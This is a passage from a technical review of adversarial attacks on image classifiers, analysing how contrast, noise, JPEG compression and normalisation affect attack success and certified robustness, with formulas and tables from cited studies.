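| p = 1 (toward grey) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% | 57% |
| p = 2 (unaltered) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% | 49% |
| p = 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% | 20% |
| p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% | under 1% |

Accuracy on unattacked images hardly changes across these settings, but resistance to attack changes enormously. This fits the idea that a fixed attack budget matters more when pixel values are close together. *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning (2020)* reports a similar trend for networks retrained at different contrast settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Robustness mostly increased with contrast, though too much contrast could reduce it.

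Ding and colleagues also found that resistance varied considerably when they retrained networks on pictures made lighter or darker with gamma mapping, which raises each pixel value to a fixed power. Like multiplication, this mapping changes the differences between pixels, stretching some and shrinking others, so it does not isolate the effect of a uniform shift. *Robust Local Features for Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training (2019)* measures how sharply an adversarially trained model's error changes with the brightness of the test pictures, which is closer to a model meeting unfamiliar lighting. Training the model to rely on local features reduced this sensitivity, but the measurement does not show how often attacks succeed on brightened pictures.

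A further experiment by Ding and colleagues shows that lower contrast does not always help an attacker. They took handwritten digits in pure black and white and pulled every pixel value toward mid-grey by a factor of 0.79, which is the same as lowering contrast around a mean of 0.5. After retraining, 98.5% of the network's predictions survived an attack with a budget of 0.3, the same as at full contrast. A network could still tell black from white because the two had moved to 0.105 and 0.895, and the attacker could bring them only as close as 0.405 and 0.595. By this calculation, the factor would have to fall below 0.6 before the attacker could make the black pixels brighter than the white ones.

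Distance between the classes did not fully predict resistance either. Ding and colleagues had chosen the factor of 0.79 so that the classes of faded digits were as far apart, on average, as those in a set of blurred digits. Only 89.6% of predictions on the blurred digits survived the same attack. Resistance therefore depends on how the differences are distributed among the pixels as well as on their overall size, and a single contrast factor does not capture that distribution.

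## Additive noise and the distance to an error

Attacks also often succeed on images with Gaussian noise, which the scaling argument for contrast does not cover. Another argument is that if random changes to a picture sometimes cause a mistake, a much smaller change in the right direction will cause one too. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) calculates how much smaller that change is.

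### From an error rate to a distance

We can treat a picture as a list of n numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose the model gets the picture right, and the boundary where its prediction becomes wrong is flat and lies at distance d (the margin). Only the part of a change that points straight towards the boundary can then cause an error.

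Gaussian noise of standard deviation s is equally strong in every direction, so the movement towards the boundary is a normal variable with standard deviation s. The picture crosses if this movement exceeds d, which happens with probability

p = Φ(−d/s),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −s · Φ⁻¹(p).

With s = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so there is an error at distance 0.23. The noise has a typical length of s√n. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, which has 150,528 values, this is about 39, or roughly 170 times the distance to the error. For a CIFAR picture, which has 3,072 values, it is 5.5, or 24 times the distance. An attacker can reach the error with a much smaller change than the noise because the whole change can be in the direction of the boundary, while noise is spread over all n directions.

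If a change of length 0.23 in that direction is spread evenly over all pixel values, it moves each value by about one level on the 0 to 255 scale for a CIFAR picture, and by about 0.15 of a level for the larger picture. An attacker would need far less than the usual budget of eight levels.

The distance also grows slowly as the error rate falls. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only about doubles the distance, from 0.23 to 0.48. This fits the finding in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) that pictures that were very stable under Gaussian noise could still be attacked. The attacked pictures kept their wrong labels until the added noise was considerably stronger than the attack, so the errors were not confined to tiny isolated regions.

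### How well the formula fits real networks

The boundaries of real networks are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on three CIFAR-10 networks and two ImageNet ones. For each test picture, they estimated the noise level at which the model misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used an iterative attack to search for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to the error they found was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network differed most from the prediction, and its errors were farther away than predicted. The attack can miss the nearest error, so the measured distances may be too large.

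The formula can fit individual pictures less well. With noise of s = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle", so the formula predicts a distance of 0.25 to that label. A targeted attack reached it at 0.19. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If the boundary with "indri" were flat, the network would have given that label to 38% of the noisy copies. Either noise changed this picture's label very often, or the boundary was far from flat.

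### Noisy pictures and their clean originals

The formula gives the distance from a clean picture to an error. Noisy pictures would be easier to attack if they were closer to an error than their clean originals, but this can't be inferred from the formula.

With a flat boundary, noise moves a picture away from the boundary as often as towards it, so the typical noisy copy is as far away as the original. Noise of this kind only spreads the distances out, which would help a weak attacker and hinder a strong one. For example, if a clean picture is at distance 0.23 and the noise has s = 0.1, an attacker who can move a picture by 0.15 always fails on the clean version but succeeds on about 20% of the noisy copies that the model classified correctly. An attacker who can move it by 0.3 always succeeds on the clean version, but on only about 75% of those noisy copies.

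The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to boundaries of any shape. If noise of standard deviation s causes errors at a rate p below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −s · Φ⁻¹(p) of an error. If the clean picture is farther from an error than this, at least half of its noisy copies are closer to an error than it is. This seems to happen with Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained network, provided that the distances found by the attack are close to the true ones.

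For the ordinarily trained networks, the evidence suggests that noise makes little difference to the distance to an error. Ford and colleagues attacked 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture and found median distances close to the theorem's limit. The distances for the clean pictures were also close to that limit, so the typical noisy copy was apparently about as far from an error as its original. However, these comparisons used noise that caused a 1% error rate, and severity 3 on ImageNet-C is far harsher.

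*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) provides indirect evidence from images made entirely of random pixels. Across various networks, photographs of things other than trucks were consistently slightly closer than random images to the region the network associates with "truck". This result gives no sign that randomness by itself brings an image closer to another class, although a random image is not the same as a noisy photograph.

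### Training on noisy pictures

If errors under noise and errors under attack are linked, training a network on noisy pictures should also increase the distance to its nearest error. Ford and colleagues tested this by adding Gaussian noise of varying strength to the training pictures. The distance did grow, though adversarial training increased it more.

Both kinds of training also had a large effect on accuracy under other corruptions. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C without any attack, averaged over the five severity levels.

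| Training | Shot noise | JPEG compression | Brightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.3% | 77.2% | 94.0% | 92.2% |
| Noise up to s = 0.1 | 91.8% | 90.0% | 91.8% | 58.9% |
| Adversarial | 82.8% | 85.4% | 87.1% | 77.0% |

At severity 5, accuracy on the contrast corruption was 85.7% after ordinary training, 55.3% after adversarial training and 19.4% after noise training. A network that has learned to ignore small random differences may also ignore the faint detail in a low-contrast picture. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (2020) found the same pattern for adversarial training on another network, VGG16. It offers the related explanation that noise mainly damages features that small changes can easily alter, while low contrast and fog mainly damage the more robust features, on which an adversarially trained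 network depends.

The gain in resistance to attack is too small to matter against the usual budget. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared training methods on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer ResNet:

| Training | Predictions that survive random changes of up to 0.1 per value | Accuracy under strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62% | 0% |
| Random noise | 82% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 97% | 46% |

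The middle column includes only pictures that the network initially classified correctly. The last column uses AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with a budget of 8/255.

This is consistent with Ford and colleagues' smaller gains. A budget of 8/255 lets an attacker move a CIFAR picture by a total length of up to 1.7, so doubling a distance of 0.23 would leave the error well within that range. By the formula, even with noise of s = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be 5 away. Networks trained on noise have far higher error rates. One that Ford and colleagues trained and tested on CIFAR-10 with s = 0.15 misclassified 22.5% of the noisy test pictures.

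*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) also found only a small gain from noise training alone, and most of it came from a larger lead for the correct class over the others. Combining noise with label smoothing, which trains a network towards less extreme probabilities, gave a much larger gain. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) changes the classifier itself, so that it bases its answer on many noisy copies of the input, and proves a minimum distance to an error for this new classifier.

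A network that resists attacks can still be worse than an ordinary one at handling noise. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small changes, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise of s = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network appeared to have learned to turn each pixel black or white, which makes its decision boundary far from flat.

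### Noise and contrast after normalisation

Batch normalisation treats noise and low contrast differently. Suppose a feature subtracts one pixel from its neighbour, and this difference has a standard deviation of 0.05 across ordinary pictures. An attacker with a budget of 16/255 can raise one pixel and lower the other, which changes the difference by 0.125, or 2.5 standard deviations.

Gaussian noise at severity 3 on ImageNet has s = 0.18. The difference between two noisy pixels gains a random part with a standard deviation of 0.18 × √2 = 0.25, so the feature's total spread becomes

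√(0.05² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.26.

With the noise added, normalisation divides everything by 0.26 instead of 0.05. This shrinks both the picture's contribution and the attacker's change to 19% of their usual strength, so the attacker's change is still 2.5 times as large as the picture's contribution. Lowering the contrast to c = 0.2, by comparison, reduces the picture's spread to 0.01 but leaves the attacker's change at 0.125.

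| Picture | Picture's own spread after normalisation | Attacker's change after normalisation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Gaussian noise, s = 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 2.5 |
| Contrast, c = 0.2 | 1 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

This calculation assumes that the attacker edits one corrupted picture in a large batch, that no values clip, and that the feature doesn't carry differences in average colour between pictures. How much signal is lost to noise also depends on the feature. A feature that compares the averages of two 64-pixel blocks cancels most of the noise, so if the picture's own differences between such blocks have a standard deviation of 0.15, they keep about 98% of their usual strength.

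The same reasoning applies to a shared-batch attack. Noise increases the spread of the benign features, so a given shift in the batch mean is smaller after normalisation, but the differences between the pictures are smaller too.

Noise can still help the attacker if its random part reduces the correct class's lead. Later layers may reduce the lead further by setting weak signals to 0, which would leave the network with less evidence for the correct class.

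Some measurements support the idea that normalisation can only partly restore the signal. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) compared a 50-layer ResNet's features on clean pictures with its features on the same pictures with Gaussian noise. Computing new normalisation statistics from noisy pictures made the two sets of features more alike, but new statistics cannot remove the random noise from an individual picture.

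Normalisation may also make networks more sensitive to noise. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019), the accuracy of a small VGG network on Gaussian noise was 9.2 points lower with batch normalisation than without it. The gap was 4.4 points on contrast and 2.0 on JPEG compression. In a larger VGG network, the gap on Gaussian noise was 26 to 28 points at severities 3 to 5. In the 2020 experiments on VGG16, networks with normalisation also did worse on noise, but they did better on contrast.

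### Adversarial patches on noisy pictures

In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested directly whether noise helps an attacker by using the same attack with and without it. The attack used adversarial patches, small, conspicuous squares designed to make a classifier output a chosen label. They tested ten ImageNet classifiers on 5,000 pictures, with Gaussian, shot or impulse noise at severity 2. Impulse noise replaces scattered pixel values with extreme ones.

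The ten patches came from *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), each with its own target label, such as "banana" or "typewriter keyboard". Each patch measures 50 by 50 pixels and covers about 5% of the picture. *ImageNet-Patch* optimised them on pictures without added noise, against three of the ten classifiers: AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet. The table gives averages over all ten classifiers, whose average accuracy on clean pictures was 76.9%.

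| Measure | Patch only | Patch and Gaussian noise | Patch and shot noise | Patch and impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46.0% | 20.4% | 19.0% | 17.1% |
| Attack success rate | 17.4% | 35.3% | 35.4% | 34.4% |

Accuracy was lowest with impulse noise on nine of the ten classifiers, which supports Kumar and Agarwal's description of impulse noise as the most destructive. Their description does not hold for attack success, which was nearly equal across the three noise types and highest with impulse noise on only two classifiers. The two transformers, a newer type of network, resisted attacks much better than the others, but the success rate on one of them, ViT-B/16, still rose from 0.7% to between 4% and 6%.

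Kumar and Agarwal report accuracy on clean pictures, pictures with a patch, and pictures with both a patch and noise, but not on pictures with noise alone. Their figures therefore do not separate the effect of the patch from the effect of the noise, which might have caused most of the additional errors by itself.

The success rates are more informative because they count only the patch's target label. *ImageNet-Patch* defines success this way, as a share of all the pictures, and Kumar and Agarwal's patch-only rates on the three original classifiers are within about three points of its rates. Noise alone could produce a target label by accident, but a noisy picture without a patch gets only one label, which can match at most one of the ten targets. Averaged over the ten patches, accidental matches therefore cannot exceed 10%. Adding 10 points to the patch-only average gives 27.4%, well below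 the measured 34% to 35%.

Gaussian noise lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 26 points and raised attack success by 32, so some pictures that were already misclassified must have switched to the attacker's label. On ResNet-50, accuracy fell by 41 points and success rose by 21, so many of the newly misclassified pictures got labels the attacker had not chosen.

Noise therefore made these patches more effective, at least on most of the older networks. This is better evidence that noise helps an attacker than the distance formula is, but it concerns a different kind of attack. A patch attack replaces part of the picture completely and does not search for the nearest error. In the dataset that Kumar and Agarwal describe, the noise also covers the patch, whereas in the two studies of adapting models the attacker alters the picture after the noise is added. Noise may make patches more effective because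 it hides the finer details of the real object but leaves a large, high-contrast patch easy to detect.

To measure how much of the effect comes from the patch's design, researchers would need to test the same noisy pictures with no patch and with a patch of random pixels. *ImageNet-Patch* includes a comparison with random patches, but without added noise. Kumar and Agarwal tested only the three noise types, so their results do not show whether lower contrast, JPEG compression or added brightness would help a patch as much.

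## JPEG compression before and after an attack

Researchers have proposed JPEG compression as a defence against attacks, yet attacks often succeed on JPEG-compressed images. On CIFAR-10-C with a patch trigger, they succeed more often on these images than on images with any other type of corruption. The compression happens at different times in the two cases. A defence compresses an image after the attacker has altered it, so JPEG's rounding also acts on the attacker's changes. In the two studies of adapting models, the compression comes before the attack, so it removes detail from the image but leaves the attacker's changes intact.

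### One coefficient in both orders

JPEG rounds each of a block's 64 coefficients to a multiple of a step size. For example, the step size might be 16, and an attacker's edit might raise or lower a coefficient of 37 by 8.

| Attacker's change | Attack, then compression | Compression, then attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 rounds to 32 | 37 rounds to 32 |
| −8 | 29 rounds to 32 | 32 − 8 = 24 |
| +8 | 45 rounds to 48 | 32 + 8 = 40 |

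JPEG compression after the attack erases the change of −8 but doubles the change of +8. If the image is compressed before the attack instead, both changes reach the classifier unaltered.

JPEG's rounding doesn't weaken every change an attacker makes. If the rounding step were 16 and the coefficients were spread evenly between multiples of 16, a change of 8 would disappear half the time and become 16 the other half, so the average change would still be 8. Compression protects against attacks mainly where the original coefficients cluster near zero, as those for fine patterns do in most photographs. For example, with a step of 50, a coefficient of 3 that the attacker raises to 11 still rounds to 0.

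Whether an attacker's changes survive compression also depends on how they are arranged. If the attacker can change each pixel by up to eight levels, a random mixture of +8 and −8 typically changes each of a block's 64 coefficients by about 8. Lightening all 64 pixels by 8 changes only the coefficient for the block's average, but by 64. This change survives because it is four whole steps of 16.

Compression before the attack can also make the attacker's change larger relative to the picture. If a coefficient of 7 rounds to 0 and the attacker then adds 8, that pattern in the classifier's input comes entirely from the attack. But coefficients much larger than the quantization step keep nearly their full size, whereas lowering the contrast shrinks them all.

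### Compression as a defence

Ford and colleagues list six papers from 2016 to 2018 on JPEG compression as a defence and note that later tests found no real gain in robustness from any of the defences in their comparison. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes the early claims as modest and adds that JPEG often leaves artefacts unlike anything in the classifier's training pictures.

Compression can still stop an attack that wasn't designed to withstand it. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Unknown Disturbances via Inverse Gradient Sample*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested targeted attacks on ImageNet pictures with a budget of 16/255. Without compression, most of the attacks succeeded nearly every time. The table shows their success rates after JPEG compression at a setting of 50%.

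| Attack | VGG19 | ResNet-34 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard iterative attack | 2.1% | 31.3% | 17.2% |
| Disturbance-tolerant method from 2018 | 93.8% | 100% | 89.2% |
| New attack | 95.8% | 100% | 91.9% |

The new attack also succeeded 91% to 99% of the time on compressed CIFAR-10 pictures, with a budget of 8/255. But compression was already a poor defence against the 2018 method, so the low success rates in the first row are due more to the attack used there than to JPEG.

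Blurring the pictures also cut the standard attack's success to below 10%, but the attack still succeeded 60% to 85% of the time after a 25% change in contrast and 71% to 92% of the time after a 25% change in brightness. Brightness gave the least protection here, although it was usually the hardest corruption for attackers in the studies of adapting models. Zhang and colleagues did not match the corruptions for strength, but the result is consistent with the fact that a uniform shift in brightness leaves the attacker's changes intact.

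Compression can sometimes reduce attack success even when the attacker plans for it. *DRIFT* (2026) tested adversarial patches against models that control robots. At JPEG qualities below about 50 to 60, attack success fell to between 0% and 12% on three of the four sets of tasks. An attacker who accounted for the compression raised success at quality 50 from 2% to 28.7%, still far below the rate without compression.

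Whether a change survives compression depends partly on its scale. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) describes faint patterns that people can add to their photographs to stop others from making deepfakes with those photographs. The patterns lie mostly in coarse and medium-sized detail, and their structure survived compression at qualities 75 and 50, as expected from the calculation for a single block.

Heavier compression removes more of an attack but also does more damage to the picture. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) studied triggers that a network had learned during training, using photographs of traffic signs. Recompressing the pictures at quality 75 lowered one trigger's success from 89% to 18%, while two versions of another trigger still succeeded 89% and 96% of the time. At quality 50, one of those versions still worked 73% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary signs had fallen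 by 6 to 9 points. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026), compression at quality 90 slightly improved the detectors' performance under attack, but at lower qualities the damage to the images outweighed the benefit.

These limits may not apply equally to every kind of compression. *Keep It Real* also tested compression by neural networks and found that systems with realistic reconstructions resisted strong attacks much better than systems with unrealistic ones.

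### Attacks on pictures that are already compressed

*Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026) compares compressing pictures before an attack with compressing them afterwards. The experiment used a fixed 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and an attack that changes every pixel in a single step. The attack lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 23.4%, and compressing the attacked pictures raised it to 45.9%. When the pictures were compressed before the attack, accuracy was only 8.5%.

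The last figure makes compression before an attack look more harmful than it was, because it seems to come from a larger budget. The breakdown by budget shows a much smaller effect:

| Budget ε (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Accuracy, attack on original pictures | Accuracy, attack on compressed pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42.1% | 38.2% |
| 0.04 | 22.8% | 19.5% |
| 0.06 | 10.0% | 8.5% |
| 0.08 | 4.5% | 3.8% |

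At equal budgets, compressing images before the attack lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.9 points. The 23.4% is close to the result for a budget of 0.04, and the 8.5% matches the result for 0.06. Compressing after the attack therefore helped the classifier far more than compressing before the attack helped the attacker.

Even the remaining gap may not come from the attack. At a budget of 0.04, the attack on original pictures overturned 71% of the correct predictions. If compression alone had lowered accuracy from 79% to 68%, an attack that overturned the same share of correct predictions would leave accuracy at 19.5%, which matches the measured result. Evans and colleagues don't report accuracy on compressed CIFAR-100 pictures without an attack, so their figures can't rule this out.

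The gaps on ImageNet are larger. The single-step attack left a 50-layer ResNet with 52.5% accuracy on original pictures and 32.6% on compressed ones. The study describes the attack budgets as identical, but its listed defaults are 0.01 for original pictures and 0.02 for compressed ones. Even without an attack, compression at quality 25 lowered the network's accuracy from 80.1% to 66.3%.

Tests on six adversarially trained networks are somewhat better evidence, because they use the same budget of 8/255 throughout. Accuracy under an iterative attack was 4.5 to 8.2 points lower when the pictures had been compressed before the attack. But here too, the accuracy on compressed pictures without an attack is missing.

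Evans and colleagues attribute their results to a shrinking margin. They made a grid of slightly altered copies around each of 100 correctly classified pictures, then compressed and classified every copy. As JPEG quality fell from 95 to 10, fewer copies were classified correctly, and the correct class's average lead over the closest competing class shrank.

This supports the idea that compression leaves classifiers with less confident predictions, but it doesn't directly measure the margin that matters when the attack comes last, because the compression also rounded the small alterations. The study's mathematical argument also has a gap. It assumes a limit on how fast the network's scores can change, which guarantees a minimum distance to an error, but the study states a maximum.

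### Why JPEG ranks differently on CIFAR and ImageNet

In the study by Nguyen and Nguyen, JPEG compression ranks first for attack success on CIFAR-10-C with the patch trigger but third from the bottom on ImageNet-C. The quality settings alone don't explain this, because ImageNet-C's are much harsher, and JPEG should rank higher there if coarser rounding were enough to help the attacker. Common JPEG software rounds using a standard table of step sizes, multiplied by a factor that depends on the quality. At severity 3 the factor is 0.84 for CIFAR-10-C and 3.33 for ImageNet-C, so a standard step of 16 becomes 13 on CIFAR-10-C and 53 on ImageNet-C.

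Relative to the other corruptions, though, JPEG does less harm on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Ford and colleagues measured the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks without adaptation or an attack. JPEG was the third easiest of the 12 corruption types they could apply themselves on ImageNet, with 56.2% accuracy, but only the ninth easiest of 15 on CIFAR-10, with 77.2%. JPEG's lower rank on ImageNet-C fits the view that attacks succeed less often where the classifier is more accurate. This doesn't explain why classifiers are relatively accurate on JPEG-compressed ImageNet images.

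The size of the blocks is a plausible reason. If an animal's ear takes up an eighth of the picture's width, it is 4 pixels wide on CIFAR, or half a block, so its shape depends on the patterns within blocks that compression rounds away. On ImageNet it is 28 pixels wide, or three and a half blocks, so much of its shape survives in the blocks' average values. With a step of 53, JPEG rounds those averages to multiples of about 7 levels out of 256, which is fine enough to preserve large shapes. Neither attack study tested this explanation.

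Another untested possibility is that ImageNet networks adapt to compression during training, because the dataset's photographs are JPEG files and already contain traces of it. Shrinking CIFAR's pictures to their very small size probably removed most such traces.

The triggers also differ in size relative to a JPEG block. Nguyen and Nguyen set the patch to 15% of the image size, which is about 5 pixels on CIFAR and 34 on ImageNet if it refers to width. The wave has a frequency of 10, so if that means ten cycles across the picture, it repeats every 3.2 pixels on CIFAR and every 22 on ImageNet. On CIFAR, JPEG ranks higher with the patch than with the wave, so the fineness of the wave can't be the main reason for JPEG's high rank, though a wave this fine might stand out on a compressed picture that has lost detail of the same size.

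JPEG ranks first on CIFAR-10-C because switching from the wave to the patch lowered attack success on every other corruption type. Pixelation dropped least, by about two points, while the others lost between 4 and 13. JPEG and pixelation both impose a grid of squares on the picture, and a 5-pixel patch would fit inside one JPEG block, so the grid might help the patch stand out. CIFAR-100-C doesn't support this explanation. Its pictures and patches are the same size as those in CIFAR-10-C, but switching to the patch raised success on JPEG by 16 points, close to the median change for all 15 types.

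The trigger alone can't explain JPEG's low rank for attack success on ImageNet-C either, because the 2023 attack by Wu and colleagues used no trigger and also succeeded relatively rarely on JPEG there.

The network and the severity levels changed along with the dataset. When Nguyen and Nguyen used a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10-C instead of the usual 32-layer one, the wave trigger's average success rate under the DeYO adaptation method fell from 91% to 41%. They don't break this result down by corruption, so JPEG's rank might change with the network too.

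To test the effect of block size, researchers could train the same type of network on small and large versions of the same photographs. They would need to scale the trigger with the photograph and adjust the JPEG quality until both networks were equally accurate on compressed photographs.

### Compression in ImageNet-C's other pictures

Any comparison between JPEG and another corruption on ImageNet-C has a further problem, because the public files of noisy and low-contrast pictures are also lightly JPEG-compressed. Ford and colleagues found that this compression can greatly reduce accuracy. They tested a network trained on noisy pictures on Gaussian noise at severity 5. It classified 57% of the pictures correctly when they added the noise in memory and passed the result straight to the network, but only 10% when they used the released files. In one example, the network was 99% confident that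 an uncompressed noisy picture showed a space shuttle, but labelled the compressed version "submarine".

The effect depends heavily on the network and the corruption. The table gives accuracy in both conditions. The noise figures are averages over all five severity levels, and the contrast figures are for severity 3.

| Network and corruption | Applied in memory | Released files |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 36.6% |
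| Noise training, Gaussian noise | 67.5% | 40.3% |
| Ordinary training, contrast | 53.9% | 42.0% |
| Noise training, contrast | 47.6% | 42.4% |

Training on noise raised accuracy on Gaussian noise by 27 points when the noise was added in memory, but by less than 4 points on the released files, which had been JPEG-compressed. The network had apparently learned to handle independent random changes to each pixel, and compression makes the changes within a block of pixels depend on each other.

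JPEG compression hurt the ordinary network more on low-contrast images than on noisy ones, with average losses over all five levels of about 9 points for contrast and 4 for Gaussian noise. This is possibly because lowering contrast shrinks the coefficients before JPEG rounds them. At a light compression setting with a rounding step of 5, a coefficient of 37 becomes 35, an error of 2. At a contrast factor of 0.2, the same coefficient is 7.4 and rounds to 5. If batch normalisation then restores the original scale, the network in effect receives 25 instead of 37.

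Attack success on the released "contrast" pictures may therefore reflect both low contrast and compression, and the same applies to noise. Comparing either corruption with JPEG means comparing lightly compressed pictures that have another corruption with heavily compressed ones. The file compression happens before the attack, so it can degrade the picture without weakening the attacker's changes. Ford and colleagues tested fixed networks without attacks, so how much this compression affects attack success against adapting models is unknown.

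However, file compression can't fully explain why attacks succeed so often on contrast. CIFAR-10-C stores its pictures as uncompressed arrays, and attacks with the wave trigger still succeed most often on its contrast pictures. For ImageNet, researchers could avoid file compression by applying every corruption in memory with the benchmark's published code and attacking those pictures instead of the released files.

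## Attacks made directly on corrupted images

In the two studies of adapting models, the attacker changes a prediction by altering other pictures in the batch. A direct attack on a fixed classifier is simpler because only the attacked picture matters. Low contrast is still one of the worst conditions for the classifier, but Gaussian noise usually does much less harm, and brightness no longer stands out as the safest corruption.

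Networks with ordinary training are of little use for this comparison. On CIFAR-10, a strong attack with a budget of 8/255 reduces their accuracy to 0% even on uncorrupted images, so corruption can't lower it further. Researchers therefore mostly test networks trained to resist attacks or noise, but this training also changes how they respond to corruption.

### Accuracy under attack by corruption type

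*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 networks, nearly all of them adversarially trained, on 23 kinds of pictures that differ from the training data. Fifteen kinds are made with the standard corruptions, each at all five severity levels. The other eight are new collections of pictures, some of them drawings or other artworks. The attacker edits each corrupted picture after it is corrupted, with a budget of 8/255 for most of the CIFAR-10 networks and 4/255 for the ImageNet ones. The main measure is robust accuracy, the share of all pictures that the network still gets right under attack.

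On CIFAR-10, contrast lowered robust accuracy by an average of 32 points and fog by 30. Noise lowered it far less, by 12 points for impulse noise, 9 for Gaussian noise and 8 for shot noise. The average loss across all the changes to the data was 18 points. Li and colleagues show the losses for JPEG compression and brightness in graphs but don't give the numbers.

Contrast therefore did more than three times as much damage as Gaussian noise, whereas attack success rates for the two were similar in the 2023 shared-batch attack on CIFAR-10-C. Noise did make Kumar and Agarwal's adversarial patches more effective, but a patch is a different kind of attack.

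A weak attack is unlikely to explain these results. Li and colleagues used a faster attack than AutoAttack, but when they compared the two on ten networks, using changed images with corruptions at severity 3, average robust accuracy differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

Although the average loss on noise was small, some networks lost much more. One lost 46 points on Gaussian noise, while three others trained with the same method had no such problem. Networks trained with AutoAugment, which alters the training pictures automatically, also had unusually large losses on noise. Li and colleagues did not find the cause.

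For most changes to the data, a network's robust accuracy on ordinary pictures predicts its robust accuracy on the changed ones very well. The prediction is less reliable for noise, fog and contrast. On ImageNet, a network that gains ten points of robust accuracy on ordinary pictures gains only about one point on foggy ones.

### Separating ordinary errors from the attack's effect

Robust accuracy can fall because a corruption causes errors by itself, or because the attack overturns more of the remaining correct predictions. If A is accuracy without an attack and s is the share of correct predictions that the attack overturns, robust accuracy is

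R = A(1 − s).

With the subscript 0 for ordinary pictures and 1 for changed ones, the loss splits into two parts:

R₀ − R₁ = (A₀ − A₁)(1 − s₀) + A₁(s₁ − s₀).

The first part is the loss that would occur if the attack overturned the same share of correct predictions as before. The second part is the additional loss from the increase in that share. The table applies this formula to four of Li and colleagues' networks. Each arrow goes from ordinary pictures to changed ones.

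| Network | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Share overturned | Loss from ordinary errors | Loss from higher share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, most robust | 93.2% → 76.0% | 70.7% → 44.4% | 24% → 42% | 13.0 points | 13.3 points |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES training | 84.9% → 66.5% | 52.6% → 31.6% | 38% → 52% | 11.4 points | 9.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, fast adversarial training | 83.3% → 64.9% | 43.3% → 25.3% | 48% → 61% | 9.6 points | 8.4 points |
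| ImageNet, most robust | 78.9% → 45.8% | 59.8% → 23.6% | 24% → 49% | 25.1 points | 11.2 points |

Ordinary errors account for about half of the loss on CIFAR-10 and more than two thirds on ImageNet. The rest comes from increased vulnerability, since the attack overturns a larger share of the predictions that were still correct. These averages give the 15 corruptions together the same weight as the four new picture collections for each dataset, so they don't show the split for any single corruption.

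If the attack overturned the same share of correct predictions at low contrast as before, robust accuracy would fall by less than ordinary accuracy, so a 32-point loss of robust accuracy would require ordinary accuracy to fall by more than 32 points. But the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in Ford and colleagues' study was right on 77.0% of low-contrast pictures and 87.1% of brightened ones, a gap of only 10 points. If Li and colleagues' networks are similar, this rough comparison suggests that the attack itself becomes much more effective at low contrast. This agrees with the argument that a fixed budget has more effect when the differences between pixels are smaller.

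### Certified radii

An attack can show that a small change fools a classifier, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no such change exists. A certified radius is a distance from the image within which provably no change can alter the prediction.

Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, measured these radii using randomized smoothing, which bases each answer on many noisy copies of the picture. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common label wins a share p of the copies, with p above one half, the certified radius is

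r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

This formula treats all the other labels as a single alternative. With σ = 0.25, a label assigned to 99% of the noisy copies has a radius of 0.58, and one assigned to 75% has a radius of 0.17. The same formula gives the distance to a flat boundary, but for a smoothed classifier the guarantee holds for a boundary of any shape. In practice, p is a conservative estimate from 100,000 noisy copies.

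The table gives Sun and colleagues' average radii for networks trained on pictures with Gaussian noise. They used σ = 0.25 for the CIFAR datasets and σ = 0.5 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Uncorrupted | Gaussian noise | JPEG compression | Brightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.461 | 0.448 | 0.440 | 0.439 | 0.137 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.238 | 0.214 | 0.209 | 0.207 | 0.051 |
| ImageNet | 0.600 | 0.342 | 0.507 | 0.419 | 0.027 |

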